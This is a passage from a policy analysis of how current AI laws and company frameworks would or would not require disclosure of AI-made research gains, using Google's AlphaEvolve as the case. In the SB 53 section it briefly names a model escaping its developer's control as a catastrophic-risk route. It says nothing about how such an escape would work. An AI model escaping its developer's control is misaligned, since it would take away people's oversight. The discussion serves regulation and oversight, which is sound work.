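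The law is unusual because it directly addresses internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't request them.

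Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A better scheduling rule involves none of these. Google might mention AlphaEvolve if it assessed whether research agents could escape control. The state would then learn that the agent existed, but would have no reason to learn about the 0.7%.

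SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Giving a model to the developer's own engineers doesn't count as a release, so a year of internal use would not trigger that report.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering AlphaEvolve. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

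According to a recital, which guides interpretation of the law, the duties for models shouldn't apply to a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. It is arguable whether this would exempt AlphaEvolve, since Borg runs the computers behind Google's services. In any case, the underlying model, Gemini, already has to comply because Google sells access to it.

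Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which Google has signed. The code asks them to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they put it on the market, and to update the report, generally at least every six months for their most capable models. The example company framework in METR (2025), which draws on the code, has separate sections for reports and updates.

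A model report has to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. Using Gemini to speed up the training of the next Gemini fits that description, so Google would probably have to mention the kernel work, and the AI Office might hear of it within about six months. But a sentence on "optimizing training code" might be enough, with no dates or percentages. The scheduling rule is less likely to appear, because it helps run data centers and doesn't develop a model. The public would normally see neither, because the code of practice calls for publishing only summaries, and only where they help with systemic risks.

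### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Google would have no incident to report from a year of trouble-free scheduling.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could see far more than a regulator who reads a summary, and might well come across an agent like AlphaEvolve. But an audit under a safety law presumably examines how the company manages the risks the law covers, so the public would be unlikely to learn about a scheduling rule from it.

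### Rules for models, and an agent that needed no new model

Coverage under each of these laws depends on how much computing went into training a model. Google built AlphaEvolve around existing models, so creating the agent would not cross any computing threshold, even though the agent let Gemini do things it could not do through repeated prompting.

Google's framework partly closes this gap. In 2024 it already counted abilities that a model would gain from foreseeable "scaffolding", the software that turns a model into a working system. Google DeepMind later wrote that it expected acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", which describes AlphaEvolve well. But Google used this expectation as a reason not to recommend even stricter security for the model itself.

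Testing a model with some scaffolding also doesn't show what the best agent built on it can do. The team that tests a model before release may give it a few hours and a simple set of tools, while an engineering team may later give it a carefully built evaluator and thousands of attempts. Google's framework allows for this by letting staff consider evidence of how much AI has actually sped up the company's research, in addition to test scores, and the gains from AlphaEvolve are evidence of this kind.

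The scheduling rule itself is even further outside the reporting rules, because it is ordinary code, not a model or an agent. If the search took a few weeks, a law on internal use of models would cover those weeks but not the following year, when Google was using the result. To cover the whole year, a law would have to apply to improvements made by AI, wherever they are used.

### Rules for catastrophes, and a gain in efficiency

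The second gap is that the rules are mainly meant to prevent severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies of this kind, and finds that they commonly set thresholds for abilities that could pose severe risk. The state laws are also about severe harm. The scheduling rule saved money and hurt no one, so it would correctly count as harmless under most of these rules.

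The case for reporting AI-made savings depends on their total number. If that number went from one a year to a hundred, the change in pace would matter even if each saving were still harmless, but none of the rules described here requires reporting that number. Calling every AI-made saving a risk would be the wrong fix, because a regulator would gain little from a list of routine improvements.

Google's acceleration level comes closest to covering AlphaEvolve, because it concerns the overall pace of AI progress. But Google itself measures that pace and decides what "substantially" means, and its disclosure clause applies only after the company finds a risk it hasn't dealt with.

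| Rule | Would anyone outside Google have to hear? | When | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework, any version | No | – | – |
| California SB 53 | Possibly the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | That the agent exists, if a risk assessment covers it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably the AI Office, for the Gemini kernel | With a new model's report or an update | That Gemini helps develop Gemini; perhaps no figures |
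| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Nothing without an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | Possibly an auditor | From 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit |

The table doesn't list the public. On these readings, none of the reporting rules would have required Google to announce the scheduling rule publicly, either before May 2025 or later.

### What other laboratories volunteer

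Companies have started to report voluntarily on research automation. In September 2026 Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This measure covers the company's research as a whole, so it is more informative than the share of Google's new code that AI generates.

Its main weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model might apply "leading" more generously than a researcher would, and a new version might rate the same work differently, which would change the index. Anthropic could test this by having people score a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for small rating errors to explain, but the exact share is uncertain.

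An index like this would not have exposed AlphaEvolve in 2024. A single agent working on a scheduler and a few kernels would have been a tiny share of Google's research, and Google might not have counted the scheduler as AI research. Indexes show how much of the work AI is doing, so outsiders would also need figures for the gains to find out what that work achieved.

OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct it and set the priorities. The claim too rests on the company's own measurements, and a single milestone announcement can't show whether automation is growing steadily or suddenly.

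A third form of voluntary reporting would give outsiders direct access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither pledge binds Google, but evaluators in its offices in 2024 could have seen the scheduling rule in use and checked the measurements, which no written report would have allowed. Whether the public heard about it would have depended on what the evaluators were allowed to examine and publish.

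These reports cannot be compared with one another because each company chose its own measure. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish would be a reasonable base for every company to report. In AlphaEvolve's case, the most useful figure would have been the share of advances that AI produced, since research spending and training efficiency could have looked normal while AI was making its first contributions.

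### The case against broad disclosure

Trade secrecy is the most serious objection to reporting rules. A company that spends money finding a cheaper way to train models loses part of the return if it has to tell competitors. Reporting only the size of a gain protects the method. In 2024 Google could have disclosed that an AI-written rule was recovering 0.7% of its computing resources and kept the formula and the number of machines secret.

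Rivals would still have learned from that sentence that the method worked in production. Some of them might be less careful than Google or work for hostile governments. News of a large gain could also push other laboratories to automate faster, which would work against the rule's aim of helping society keep up.

Confidential reporting would address much of this objection. California already has a channel for it, and the state could ask companies to add the total gain from AI-made improvements over the period to the summaries it receives. It could publish combined totals for all companies a year later, so the public would learn about the trend no later than it learned about AlphaEvolve. But because there are only a few large developers, each company might be able to use the combined total to work out roughly what the others had gained.

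Confidentiality prevents outside researchers from checking the figures. An emergency-services office is unlikely to have staff who can judge a claim about kernel speed, and it can't measure Google's fleet. Embedded evaluators could do some of that checking if the law gave them access and let them report to the regulator.

The burden depends on what companies have to report. ECO alone had made more than 6,400 changes to Google's code by March 2025, so requiring a separate form for each would be excessive. A quarterly total, with details only for gains above some size, would take much less work. Google DeepMind says it may use information about its own progress in speeding up AI research to judge whether a model has reached the acceleration level. If it already collects that information, reporting a summary should take little extra work.

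An AI-made improvement is harder to define. For the training kernel, engineers set up the problem and AlphaEvolve wrote the heuristic. A company could credit the whole 1% to AI to look advanced, or to its engineers to avoid attention. A simple rule would count any change in production if a model wrote most of the final code. That would include AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and ECO's edits, but leave out cases where the AI supplied the idea and a person wrote the code. Those cases may become more important as models take on more of the research.
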